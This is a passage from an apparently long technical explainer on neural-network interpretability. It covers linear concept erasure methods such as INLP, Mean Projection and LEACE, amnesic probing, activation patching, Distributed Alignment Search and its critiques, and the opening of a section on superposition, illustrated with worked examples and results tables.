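3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, and stop when it does no better than guessing.

If the weights form a single unit vector w, the projection multiplies each vector by the matrix P = I − wwᵀ. Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and wwᵀ is the table of products of w's coordinates. For w = (0.6, 0.8), the rows of P are (0.64, −0.48) and (−0.48, 0.36). In the invented four-word table, P takes queen, (9, 2), to

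(0.64 × 9 − 0.48 × 2, −0.48 × 9 + 0.36 × 2) = (4.8, −3.6).

Since w is the direction g, this is the earlier projection onto the line along r, which gives king and queen the same vector. It also maps man and woman to the same point, (0.8, −0.6).

One round is enough here only because the classifier's weights are parallel to the step from man to woman. In the stretched version of the table, which doubles the second coordinates, man is (2, 2), woman is (5, 10), king is (6, −4) and queen is (9, 4). The step is now (3, 8), but the classifier's weights are proportional to (0.6, 0.4). Projecting onto their nullspace leaves each word with one number, which is −0.6 for man, −5.5 for woman, 6.7 for king and 1.7 for queen. Labeling words above 2 male and the rest female is right for three of the four, so gender is not yet guarded. A second round would delete the only remaining direction, and with it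 the difference between royal and common words.

#### Results on GloVe

Ravfogel and colleagues applied the method to GloVe vectors of the 150,000 most common words. They took the 7,500 most male and 7,500 most female words along he − she, plus 7,500 neutral words. Before removal, a linear classifier separated male from female words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance. The clusters that Gonen and Goldberg had found also disappeared, and the three WEAT associations were no longer significant. However, much of the bias in the neighbours of professions remained, and the correlation fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

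The learned directions removed more gender information than the hand-picked ones. A linear classifier's accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after deleting the ten pair differences of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Those pairs include pronouns and family members, but many words that carry gender information, such as those for sports or clothes, have little to do with either.

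A small neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender from the projected vectors with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues had expected this because the method guards only against linear classifiers.

#### Costs and gains in classifying biographies

They also tested INLP on 393,423 short biographies from the web, with a linear classifier that predicts which of 28 professions each person has. They measured bias in each profession as the gap between the shares of men and women that the classifier labels correctly. For example, if it recognises 90% of male surgeons and 70% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.2. The table gives the root mean square of the gap over all professions. BERT is a transformer from Google, trained to fill in missing words.

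| Input to the classifier | Rounds | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 100 | 78.2% | 80.1% | 0.203 | 0.124 |
| Sum of word vectors | 150 | 78.1% | 73.0% | 0.184 | 0.089 |
| BERT activation | 300 | 80.9% | 75.2% | 0.184 | 0.095 |

For word vectors and BERT, the method halved the gap but lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. It also reduced the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women more than editing the text did. With word vectors, the correlation fell from 0.896 to 0.425. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who compiled the biographies, had lowered it only to 0.71 by deleting names and pronouns.

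### Do many rounds mean many dimensions?

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the gender subspace has dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions. Two studies from 2022 contradict this.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) introduced Mean Projection in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. The method averages the vectors of each class and deletes the direction of the difference between the averages. On the same GloVe words, one such projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male and female words to 50.6%, while INLP took 14 rounds to reach that level. INLP needed more rounds because its classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes and so depends mainly on the words closest to the boundary, whereas Mean Projection uses every word.

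Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set a classifier and a projection against each other. Training adjusts the classifier's weights θ to lower the prediction error and the projection P to raise it:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ loss(y, θ · Px),

where y is the label of vector x and P may delete only k directions. With k = 1, accuracy on the GloVe words dropped to almost 50%, whereas INLP had not reached chance after deleting 20 directions. The contrast was just as clear on BERT's vectors for the biographies. A hundred rounds of INLP brought accuracy on gender from 99.3% to 53.2%, but lowered accuracy on professions from 79.1% to 71.9%. A single adversarial direction brought accuracy on gender to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% that comes from always guessing the more common gender, and left accuracy on professions at 78.9%.

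In the same study, deleting up to ten principal components of the gendered word pairs hardly affected how well a classifier predicted gender. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier result of 80.7%, because ten components of ten differences span the same subspace as the differences. The earlier experiment also included neutral words, which may explain the discrepancy.

#### Why one direction is enough

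*LEACE* (2023) explains these results with a theorem. A concept is linearly guarded exactly when every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the label. For two classes, let z be 1 for one class and 0 for the other, let p be the share of vectors with z = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the class means. Then

Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

so zero covariance means equal class means.

Equal class means guard the concept because training a linear classifier minimises a loss that is convex in the classifier's weighted sum of coordinates. For such a loss, the average over a class is at least the loss at the class mean. So if all class means coincide, no linear classifier can do better than one that gives the same answer for every vector. If the means differ, a classifier with small weights in the direction of the difference does slightly better than a constant answer.

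The covariance with a binary label is a single vector, so deleting the direction μ₁ − μ₀ is enough to remove it. For k classes, deleting k − 1 directions is enough.

Deleting one direction can stop dozens of others from predicting gender, because a single difference between class means has a component along many directions. For example, if the class means differ by (1, 0), they also differ along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), which are orthogonal to each other. Deleting (1, 0) removes the difference along both. The theorem also explains why words stay separable after g is deleted, because the part of μ₁ − μ₀ orthogonal to g remains.

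The number of directions removed is therefore weak evidence about how gender is represented. Removing one direction can make any binary label linearly unreadable in any set of vectors, even if the labels come from coin tosses. INLP's larger number is equally uninformative because it depends on how far the classifier's weights diverge from the difference in means. The classifier's accuracy before removal is informative because it shows that gender is linearly readable.

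#### What else each method removes

The LEACE method (short for "least-squares concept erasure") also minimises the average squared distance that the vectors move. For two classes it computes

r(x) = x − [a · (x − μ)] m, with a = Σ⁻¹m / (m · Σ⁻¹m),

where μ is the mean of all the vectors, m is μ₁ − μ₀ and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. The weights a estimate how much of m each vector contains, and the method subtracts that amount. In the stretched four-word example, m is (3, 8) and a is (0.12, 0.08). The estimate is 0.5 for both female words and −0.5 for both male ones, so man and woman meet halfway at (3.5, 6), and king and queen meet at (7.5, 0).

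The table compares the methods on this example. The distance between man and king shows how much of the royalty information survives.

| Method | Directions deleted | Best linear accuracy on gender | Distance from man to king |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 7.2 |
| INLP, one round | 1 | 75% | 7.2 |
| INLP, two rounds | 2 | 50% | 0 |
| Mean Projection | 1 | 50% | 5.9 |
| LEACE | 1 | 50% | 7.2 |

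Mean Projection shortens the distance between man and king because the step from one to the other, (4, −6), is not orthogonal to the direction it removes, (3, 8). LEACE preserves the distance because the dot product of its weights a with that step is zero.

Real embeddings show similar side effects. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words, Mean Projection changed 8 of the 120 neighbours and INLP changed 43. INLP also raised the correlation between the vectors' similarities and human ratings from 0.373 to 0.489, but mostly because it reduced the number of dimensions, not because it removed gender. Most of the improvement came after gender accuracy had already fallen almost to chance, and random projections had a similar effect. One Mean Projection followed by 34 random ones gave an average correlation of 0.478, and 35 random projections alone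 gave 0.447.

Removing gender from the vectors does not guarantee fair predictions either. *LEACE* reports that erasing gender from BERT's vectors for the biographies reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and accuracy on professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. Refitting the profession classifier to the erased vectors raised its accuracy to 78.1% but also widened the gap to 0.158.

### What linear erasure misses

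Suppose a concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a pattern known as exclusive-or. Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the covariance with the label is zero and linear erasure changes nothing. But the product of the coordinates is 1 where the concept is present and −1 where it is absent, and a small neural network can learn this rule and classify all four points correctly.

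The example also shows that the guarantee concerns loss rather than accuracy. A straight line can put three of the four points on the correct side. But the linear classifier with the lowest loss gives every point a probability of one half, because any line that lowers the loss on three points raises it by more on the fourth. Haghighatkhah and colleagues note a related weakness of using averages, which is that a few outliers can pull a class mean so far from the other points that the classes remain largely separable after the projection. They therefore propose another projection, based on a multidimensional median, which limits how well any linear classifier can do but takes a lot of computation.

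Real vectors contain a lot of nonlinear information about gender. Small neural networks recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and over 90% after adversarial erasure. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022), kernel classifiers recovered gender from GloVe and BERT vectors with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Ravfogel and colleagues then extended adversarial erasure to kernels. This protected against classifiers with the same kernel, but classifiers with other kernels could still recover gender.

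A nonlinear classifier could reach these accuracies even if the embeddings do not store gender along a curve. Female-leaning words might cluster around topics such as family and fashion, and male-leaning words around sport and war. Linear erasure gives the two classes the same average but leaves the clusters in different places, so a nonlinear classifier can predict gender by recognising the topic. Hiding gender completely would mean deleting much of the words' meaning. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical method can protect vectors against every nonlinear classifier without damaging them.

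### Leakage within subgroups

Linear guarding applies to a dataset as a whole and can fail within parts of it. In the exclusive-or example, the second coordinate determines the class among the two points whose first coordinate is 1. Similarly, gender might be guarded across all the biographies but still be recoverable among nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues warned of this problem in 2020, so in each round they trained the gender classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession.

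He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that guarding a concept overall can conflict with guarding it within groups. They consider a hospital that shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The vectors should not reveal whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of earlier treatment. In their data, 88% of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of the other 17,814.

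Suppose the tube is linearly guarded within each diagnosis. The mean vector then depends only on the diagnosis: it is μ₁ for images with a pneumothorax and μ₀ for the rest. Images with a tube have the mean 0.88μ₁ + 0.12μ₀, and those without have 0.11μ₁ + 0.89μ₀. The difference is 0.77(μ₁ − μ₀), which must be zero if the tube is also to be guarded overall, so μ₁ = μ₀. But then the pneumothorax is linearly guarded too, and a linear classifier cannot use the vectors to predict the diagnosis. The same argument works whenever the concept and the groups are associated.

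The experimental results matched the proof. After LEACE, an attacker who used only the vectors predicted the tube less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so a standard audit would find no leak. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the vectors still revealed the tube. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces. Leakage within groups persisted in all four vision models, and the gap between the overall and within-group audits was wider for pairs that were more strongly associated.

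Their alternative deletes the covariance between vector and label within each group, which removes at most two directions when both labels are binary. It allows the vectors to contain as much information about the tube as the diagnosis does. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the linear accuracy on pneumothorax lost with LEACE. Leakage within groups was not clearly lower than with LEACE, but it stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

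In a 2020 experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues found that removing a concept reduced accuracy more when the concept was strongly associated with the task. They removed information about whether tweets were in African American English or Standard American English from a sentiment classifier. When the two dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, accuracy fell from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English, it fell from 84% to 67%.

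He and colleagues worked with images, but their proof holds for any vectors. The direction one must delete to hide gender therefore depends on the population, so the direction for nurses may differ from the one for people in general.

### Amnesic probing

These experiments don't show whether a network uses the information they remove. To find out, Elazar and colleagues (2021) developed amnesic probing. They removed a concept from BERT's activations with INLP, ran the rest of the network on the altered activations, and checked whether its predictions of hidden words changed. They also deleted random directions for comparison, since almost any change to a network makes its predictions somewhat worse. If removing the concept harms the predictions more than deleting random directions does, the network probably relied on the concept.

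*LEACE* repeats the experiment for parts of speech such as noun and verb. There are 18 classes, so LEACE needs to delete only 17 dimensions. INLP deleted 360 of BERT's 768 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict the part of speech better than chance. Each test altered one layer.

INLP did the most damage at layer 6, while LEACE had only a mild effect up to layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. The random control deleted 18 dimensions, which makes it a fair comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which deleted twenty times as many. Much of INLP's effect could therefore come from losing so many dimensions rather than from losing part-of-speech information.

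Linear classifiers predict parts of speech best from layers earlier than the one where erasing them with LEACE did the most damage. The layer where a concept is easiest to read is therefore not always the one where it matters most to the output.

A network might recover a concept in later layers after losing it in one, so *LEACE* also removes part-of-speech information from every layer in turn in two families of larger language models, LLaMA and Pythia. The table gives the prediction error in bits per byte of text, so lower is better. SAL is an older method that also achieves linear guarding but doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column gives the error from predicting each token using only its overall frequency.

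| Model | Unchanged | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Deleting the part-of-speech directions at least doubled the error, while deleting random directions made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the models depend on something in those directions, but weaker evidence that they depend on parts of speech in particular, because the deletion also removes any other information that varies with part of speech along those directions.

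The size of the effect also depends on the method. SAL impaired prediction far more than LEACE did, although both prevent linear classifiers from recovering parts of speech, so some of SAL's effect must come from destroying other information. Even with LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than token frequencies alone would. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still do better than that, so the altered activations probably disrupted its later layers in other ways. Deleting a concept can produce activations that never occur in normal use. Researchers can reduce this risk by substituting values from another input instead.

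## Intervention: swapping part of a representation between inputs

Deleting a concept from an activation, as in amnesic probing, can show that a network depends on the concept, but not how the network responds to different values of the concept. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, can show this by replacing part of the activation with the corresponding part from another input.

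### Predicting the result of a swap

Suppose a network answers the question "is (a = b) the same as (c = d)?" The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables: L is true if a equals b, and R is true if c equals d. It then answers yes if L and R have the same value.

To test whether the network works this way, we take a base input, (A, A, B, C), and a source input, (D, E, F, F), and copy L from the source to the base.

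| | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A, A, B, C | true | false | no |
| Source: D, E, F, F | false | true | no |
| Base with L from the source | false | false | yes |

The algorithm outputs "no" for both inputs but "yes" after the swap, so a network that repeats its output for either input will not match the algorithm here.

We have to guess which part of an activation in the network stores L. We run the network on the source and record the values in that part, then run it on the base with the recorded values replacing the base's own. If the network now answers yes, it agrees with the algorithm. We can test R in the same way, or replace both variables at once, using a different source for each.

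An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if it correctly predicts the results of all such matched interventions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, set out the general theory. Let N_I be the state of the network under an intervention I, and A_J the state of the algorithm under the matching intervention J. An input counts as an intervention too, because it fixes the values of the input neurons. The condition is

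τ(N_I) = A_J,

where τ translates a state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The translation simplifies the network in three steps. It ignores neurons that correspond to no variable, merges the others into one group per variable, and treats many different activations of a group as the same value. For example, the group for L might have a different activation for each pair of objects, but every activation counts as either true or false.

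Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose weights they set by hand to solve the equality task. Four neurons in its first hidden layer store L and the other four store R. Three possible objects give 81 inputs, and so 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two sources. The algorithm correctly predicts the network's answer for every combination.

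Trained networks seldom match an algorithm so exactly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. For n inputs and one source at a time, it is

IIA = (1/n²) × Σ [N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where the sum runs over every base b and source s, N(b, s) and A(b, s) are the outputs after the swap, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

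A part of the network that has no effect on the output can still have an IIA far above zero. In the equality task, if half of all pairs match, a random source has the same value of L as the base half of the time. In those cases the algorithm predicts no change, so a swap that does nothing counts as correct. Chance IIA in this task is therefore 50%.

### Swapping whole vectors in BERT

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) reported the first large test of this kind on a language task. The aim was to find where a network stores its variables. The task was natural language inference, in which a program decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

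The experiments used pairs of artificial sentences, each with two quantifiers (every, not every, some or no) and optional adjectives, adverbs and negation. An algorithm had labelled each pair by working up a tree. It found the relations between matching words, then between matching phrases, and finally between the whole sentences, using the relations found at each step to work out the next. The training set contained barely enough information to determine the test answers, so memorising it was unhelpful.

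| Model | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.99% | 88.50% |
| BiLSTM (a recurrent network that reads in both directions) | 99.42% | 46.32% |
| Earlier network with the tree built in | 99.65% | 80.21% |

BERT did better than a network designed around the tree, which suggested that BERT had learned something like the tree. This was more likely because the training data also included labelled pairs of phrases for every step of the algorithm. BERT trained without these pairs reached a test accuracy of only 54.51%.

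The tree has 14 intermediate variables. Geiger and colleagues tested each one separately, using a version of the algorithm that computes only that variable before the final answer. They looked for each variable in 11 of BERT's 12 layers, at the positions of the words involved (both nouns, for the relation between two nouns) and at the special tokens that mark the start of the input and the ends of the sentences.

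The experiment swapped the whole vector at each location, so it tests where a variable is stored but not whether it is stored linearly. The swap would transfer a relation just as well if BERT stored it along a curve or in a pattern that no linear classifier could read.

Geiger and colleagues also used a stricter measure of success than IIA. They took 1,000 examples that the model had classified correctly and tried the swap on all million ordered pairs. They searched for the largest subset within which every swap, in both directions, had the predicted result. At least one of these swaps had to change the answer, so that a location with no effect would not count as a success. For almost all of the variables, the subset was a significant part of the 1,000 examples in BERT and much smaller in the BiLSTM. BERT thus follows the algorithm on some inputs, but the result gives little evidence about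 how it handles the rest.

Probes could read the relation between the objects of the two sentences (with their adjectives) at nearly every location, but swaps worked at only a few. They worked best in the fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the premise. So at most locations where a probe can read the relation, changing it does not control the answer.

### Distributed Alignment Search

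To test whether a variable has a direction, researchers have to swap part of a vector and leave the rest unchanged. The simplest way is to swap individual neurons, but this fails if each neuron mixes several variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 (false) or 1 (true). The network rotates the point (p, q) by 20 degrees to get the values of two hidden neurons, and outputs true if their sum is above 1.8.

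The two neurons have the values −0.34 and 0.94 for the input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). According to the algorithm, copying p from (1, 1) to (0, 1) should make the output true. If we copy the first neuron, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the network outputs false. The network represents p along the direction (0.94, 0.34) rather than in a single neuron, so we need to undo the rotation before copying. This gives p and q separate coordinates. Copying the coordinate for p and rotating back gives neuron values of 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, and the network outputs true.

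Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) generalises this procedure. It rotates the activations of a layer into new coordinates, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, and rotates back. If the columns of Q are orthogonal unit vectors that span the swapped subspace, the new activation is

h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

The matrix QQᵀ projects onto the subspace, so the formula changes only the part of the activation in that subspace. In the invented four-word table, let king, (6, −2), be the base and woman, (5, 5), the source, and let Q contain only the gender direction g = (0.6, 0.8). Woman minus king is (−1, 7), and its component along g is −0.6 + 5.6 = 5. The new vector is (6, −2) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (9, 2), which is queen, with the gender of woman and the royalty of king.

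DAS and nullspace projection both act on a linear subspace, but nullspace projection deletes the activation's component there, while DAS replaces it with the component from another real input. A successful swap in one dimension is evidence for the third meaning of "direction", in which moving an activation along the direction changes what the network does.

A successful swap supports a weaker claim when the subspace has more than one dimension, because the swap copies everything in the subspace, regardless of how the network arranges it. For example, a variable encoded in the exclusive-or pattern would pass the test if the subspace contained both of its coordinates, even though no linear classifier could recover it.

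#### How DAS finds the rotation

A researcher chooses the algorithm, the layer and the number of dimensions for each variable. The program then learns the rotation by repeating four steps:

1. Pick a base input, one or more source inputs and the variables to swap, and compute the algorithm's answer after the swap.
2. Perform the matching swap in the network with the current rotation.
3. Run the remaining layers, and measure how far the network's output probabilities are from the algorithm's answer (the cross-entropy loss).
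4. Adjust the rotation slightly, by gradient descent, to reduce this loss.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. For the equality task, Geiger and colleagues used 640,000 such examples to learn each rotation. The program needs no labels for what the activations represent, because the algorithm gives all the target outputs, but it scores a rotation only by the outputs that rotation produces.

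### What the swaps found

#### Equality

Geiger and colleagues trained small networks with three hidden layers on the equality task until they answered every test question correctly. The objects were random vectors, and the test used vectors the networks had not seen in training. They then compared three algorithms that all solve the task: one that computes both L and R, one that computes only L before the final step, and one that just stores the first object. The table gives the highest IIA for each algorithm across several layer widths and subspace sizes.

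| Variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Neuron search, layer 1 | Nearest neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L and R | 100% | 67% | 53% | 60% | 73% |
| L only | 99% | 65% | 50% | 64% | 60% |
| First object | 52% | 55% | 52% | 50% | 46% |

The neuron search tried only groups of adjacent neurons. Neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the search could have missed a better group of non-adjacent ones. The last column comes from replacing the learned rotation with the closest one that only reorders neurons or reverses their signs, which doesn't cover every possible group either. Searching all of them would have taken an estimated 600 million seconds for this small network, compared with about 500 seconds for DAS. The gap between 100% and 73% is still large, and it supports the view that the network spreads L and R over many neurons.

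The claim that equality is a direction depends on how many dimensions each variable needs. In the network with 16 neurons per layer, IIA for L and R was 88% with one dimension per variable, 97% with two, and 100% with eight. One direction per variable therefore predicts the results of most swaps, but not all. With eight dimensions each, the two variables fill the whole layer, so the 100% shows that the layer divides into two linear subspaces, not that each variable is a single direction.

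Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the subspace for L just stored the objects a and b, leaving later layers to compare them. They learned a second rotation within this subspace and tried to swap only the identity of a. The IIA was 51%, about chance. They conclude that the network stores the relation rather than the objects.

#### Negation

The second experiment used BERT on a simpler kind of inference. The premise and hypothesis differ in one word, which is more general or more specific in the hypothesis. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi". Negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "the people are not playing sitars" does not entail "the people are not playing instruments". The proposed algorithm has two variables, one for whether the premise's word entails the hypothesis's word and one for whether the sentences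 contain a negation.

BERT solved the task perfectly. In its ninth layer, which has 768 dimensions, DAS found two 256-dimensional subspaces that gave an IIA of 100% for both variables together. The nearest alignment with neurons scored 51%. The paper also gives figures for a search over groups of neurons, but they are identical to those of the equality experiment. This looks like a copying error, so the figures are not usable as evidence.

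This time, the check on the subspace had the opposite result. Within the subspace for the relation between the two words, a second rotation made it possible to swap the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 98%. The subspace stored the two words rather than their relation, which later layers computed from them. Copying both words also copies their relation, so an IIA of 100% did not show which concept the subspace stored. Researchers discovered this only because they tested a second hypothesis.

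All these figures are the best of three runs, measured on the same examples DAS used to learn the rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) repeated the equality experiment with separate test data and found the same pattern for rotations, with accuracy falling sharply by the third layer.

### Can a swap work through a dormant pathway?

Intervening on a learned subspace can change the output in the intended way even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and colleagues raised this objection in 2023 in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* Sutter and colleagues summarise the objection by saying that the intervention may alter the network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without directly controlling the feature the researchers meant to change.

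An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network reads a first name and writes "she" or "he", and one of its layers has three coordinates:

- The first is 1 for women's names and −1 for men's, but later layers ignore it.
- The second is 0 for every name. It forms the dormant pathway, because later layers would respond to it if it ever changed.
- The third is 0.5 for women's names and −0.5 for men's, and later layers use it.

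The network outputs "she" if the sum of the second and third coordinates is positive. Suppose the base is a man's name, (−1, 0, −0.5), and the source is a woman's name, (1, 0, 0.5). Swapping along the first axis alone gives (1, 0, −0.5), and the network still outputs "he". Swapping along the second axis alone changes nothing. But swapping along the diagonal between these two axes, (0.71, 0.71, 0), gives (0, 1, −0.5). The second and third coordinates now sum to 0.5, so the network outputs "she".

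The diagonal combines the first coordinate, which varies with gender but doesn't affect the output, with the second, which affects the output but is the same for every input. Swapping along the diagonal changes the second coordinate by half of the difference between the two inputs' first coordinates. The swap also works in the other direction, from "she" to "he", so the diagonal has an IIA of 100%. The third coordinate, which the network actually uses, also has an IIA of 100%. DAS could return either one, because it evaluates directions only by the network's output.

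The example also shows that a swap can produce an unrealistic activation even when the values it copies come from a real input. Every name, including the source, has a second coordinate of 0, but the swap sets that coordinate to 1. Swapping whole vectors, as in the 2021 experiment, avoids this particular problem because the vector at that location comes unchanged from a real input.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, they argued that these illusions may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating a swap rather than fundamental flaws of the method, and that whether something counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. In the example, the diagonal controls the output, and the algorithm predicts every swap along it. This is an illusion only if having a causal role also means explaining how the network chooses a pronoun for ordinary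 names. Atticus Geiger co-authored both papers, so the dispute is not between two separate groups of researchers.

The second meaning is the one that matters for the claim that concepts are directions, and a high IIA alone doesn't establish it. In the example, a researcher could expose the problem by splitting the diagonal into its two parts and swapping each separately.

### Can any network match any algorithm?

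DAS considers only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if one replaces the rotation with any invertible function φ. The program would then compute φ for the base and the source, swap some of the coordinates, and apply the inverse of φ to get back an activation. They proved that, under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that solves it:

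- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- In every layer, different inputs have different activations.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The layers can accommodate the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The equality task shows how the proof works. Every input has its own activation, so the activation determines the input. We can therefore define φ to put the value of L in one coordinate and a code for the whole input in the others. Copying a different value of L from a source produces a combination that no real input has, because the code belongs to an input with the old value. We can define the inverse of φ to send this combination to any unused activation, so we pick one that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts.

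The inverse then works like a lookup table of the algorithm's answers, and the network passes them on. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting. The theorem guarantees that such a function exists, but not that a program could learn it from a limited number of examples.

#### Tests on untrained networks

To see whether a program could learn such a map in practice, they replaced the rotation with an invertible neural network. In trained equality networks, rotations had found L and R in the first layer but not in the third, while the nonlinear maps had an IIA close to 100% in all three. The conclusion that the variables are in the first layer but not the third therefore depends on looking for them with a rotation.

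The most complex maps had an IIA of over 80% in the first layer of equality networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover this result, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person mentioned. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a nonlinear map had an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size.

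For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test at different points in its training. The model began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA from the start, so its IIA did not show when the model acquired the ability. With rotations, IIA rose roughly along with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

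Unlike the function in the proof, these maps worked on new sentences. But the IIA was low when the test sentences contained only names absent from the training sentences. The maps had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the variable. Testing on new names is therefore a useful safeguard, although it doesn't determine how complex a map researchers should allow.

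#### Linearity as an assumption and a finding

DAS can fail because it is restricted to rotations. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters and preserves all lengths and angles, so it has little capacity to solve the task itself. When DAS succeeds on new inputs with a small subspace, the network must already have separated the variable from the rest of the activation in a way that a flat subspace can capture, so the result is evidence of linear structure in the network.

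DAS assumes that a network stores variables linearly, so a low IIA may mean either that the network lacks the variable or that it stores the variable nonlinearly. Allowing nonlinear maps doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because a sufficiently flexible map succeeds whether or not the network computes the variable. Geiger and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that rotations might miss a variable on a curved surface, but they thought researchers were unlikely to need nonlinear maps because the connections within neural networks are linear.

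The Pythia results partly support this expectation, since the IIA of rotations followed what the model could do and that of complex maps did not. Sutter and colleagues say this might incline one towards the linear representation hypothesis, but that they cannot formally justify the step. They also note that the IIA of rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a rotation may partly learn the task.

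Geiger and colleagues had seen a milder form of the same effect. They applied DAS to equality networks with random weights, whose accuracy was at chance. In small networks the IIA was also at chance, but it rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. This is because a larger layer contains more random structure that the search can use. An IIA of 90% in a wide layer is therefore hard to interpret without the IIA of an untrained network of the same size.

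## Controlled training: when a small network stores more features than it has dimensions

Swapping single neurons fails when each neuron mixes several variables, but some neurons respond to only one thing. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has neurons that respond to curves. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons in large language models seldom correspond to a single clean feature.

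Polysemantic neurons have two possible geometric explanations. One is that the feature directions are orthogonal but don't line up with the neurons, like gender and royalty in the invented four-word table. Rotating the axes would then separate them. The other is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so no rotation can give every feature its own coordinate.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to work on embeddings by Arora and colleagues and by Goh. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of superposition in a neural network, so they trained small networks on artificial features to see whether it would occur.

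### Room for nearly orthogonal directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d orthogonal directions, but for vastly more that are nearly orthogonal. Garg and colleagues give a standard proof that uses random vectors. Let each coordinate be 1/√d or −1/√d, decided by a coin toss, so that every vector has length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is an average of d random signs and is usually close to zero. The probability that its size exceeds μ is at most 2 exp(−dμ²/2). A set of m vectors has about m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair exceeds μ is at most

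m² exp(−dμ²/2).

If this number is below 1, some set of m vectors has no such pair. For d = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, it is below 1 even when m is 50 billion. A space of 10,000 dimensions therefore contains at least 50 billion directions that are all within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another. Doubling the dimension raises the number of directions above 10²¹.

The drawback of superposition is interference. When several features are active, the component of the activation along one feature's direction includes a small contribution from each of the others. If 100 other features are active at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.1 or −0.1 with that direction, their contributions typically add up to about 1, as large as the signal from the feature itself at strength 1. At worst they add up to 10. Superposition is therefore practical only if few features are active at once.

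### The toy model

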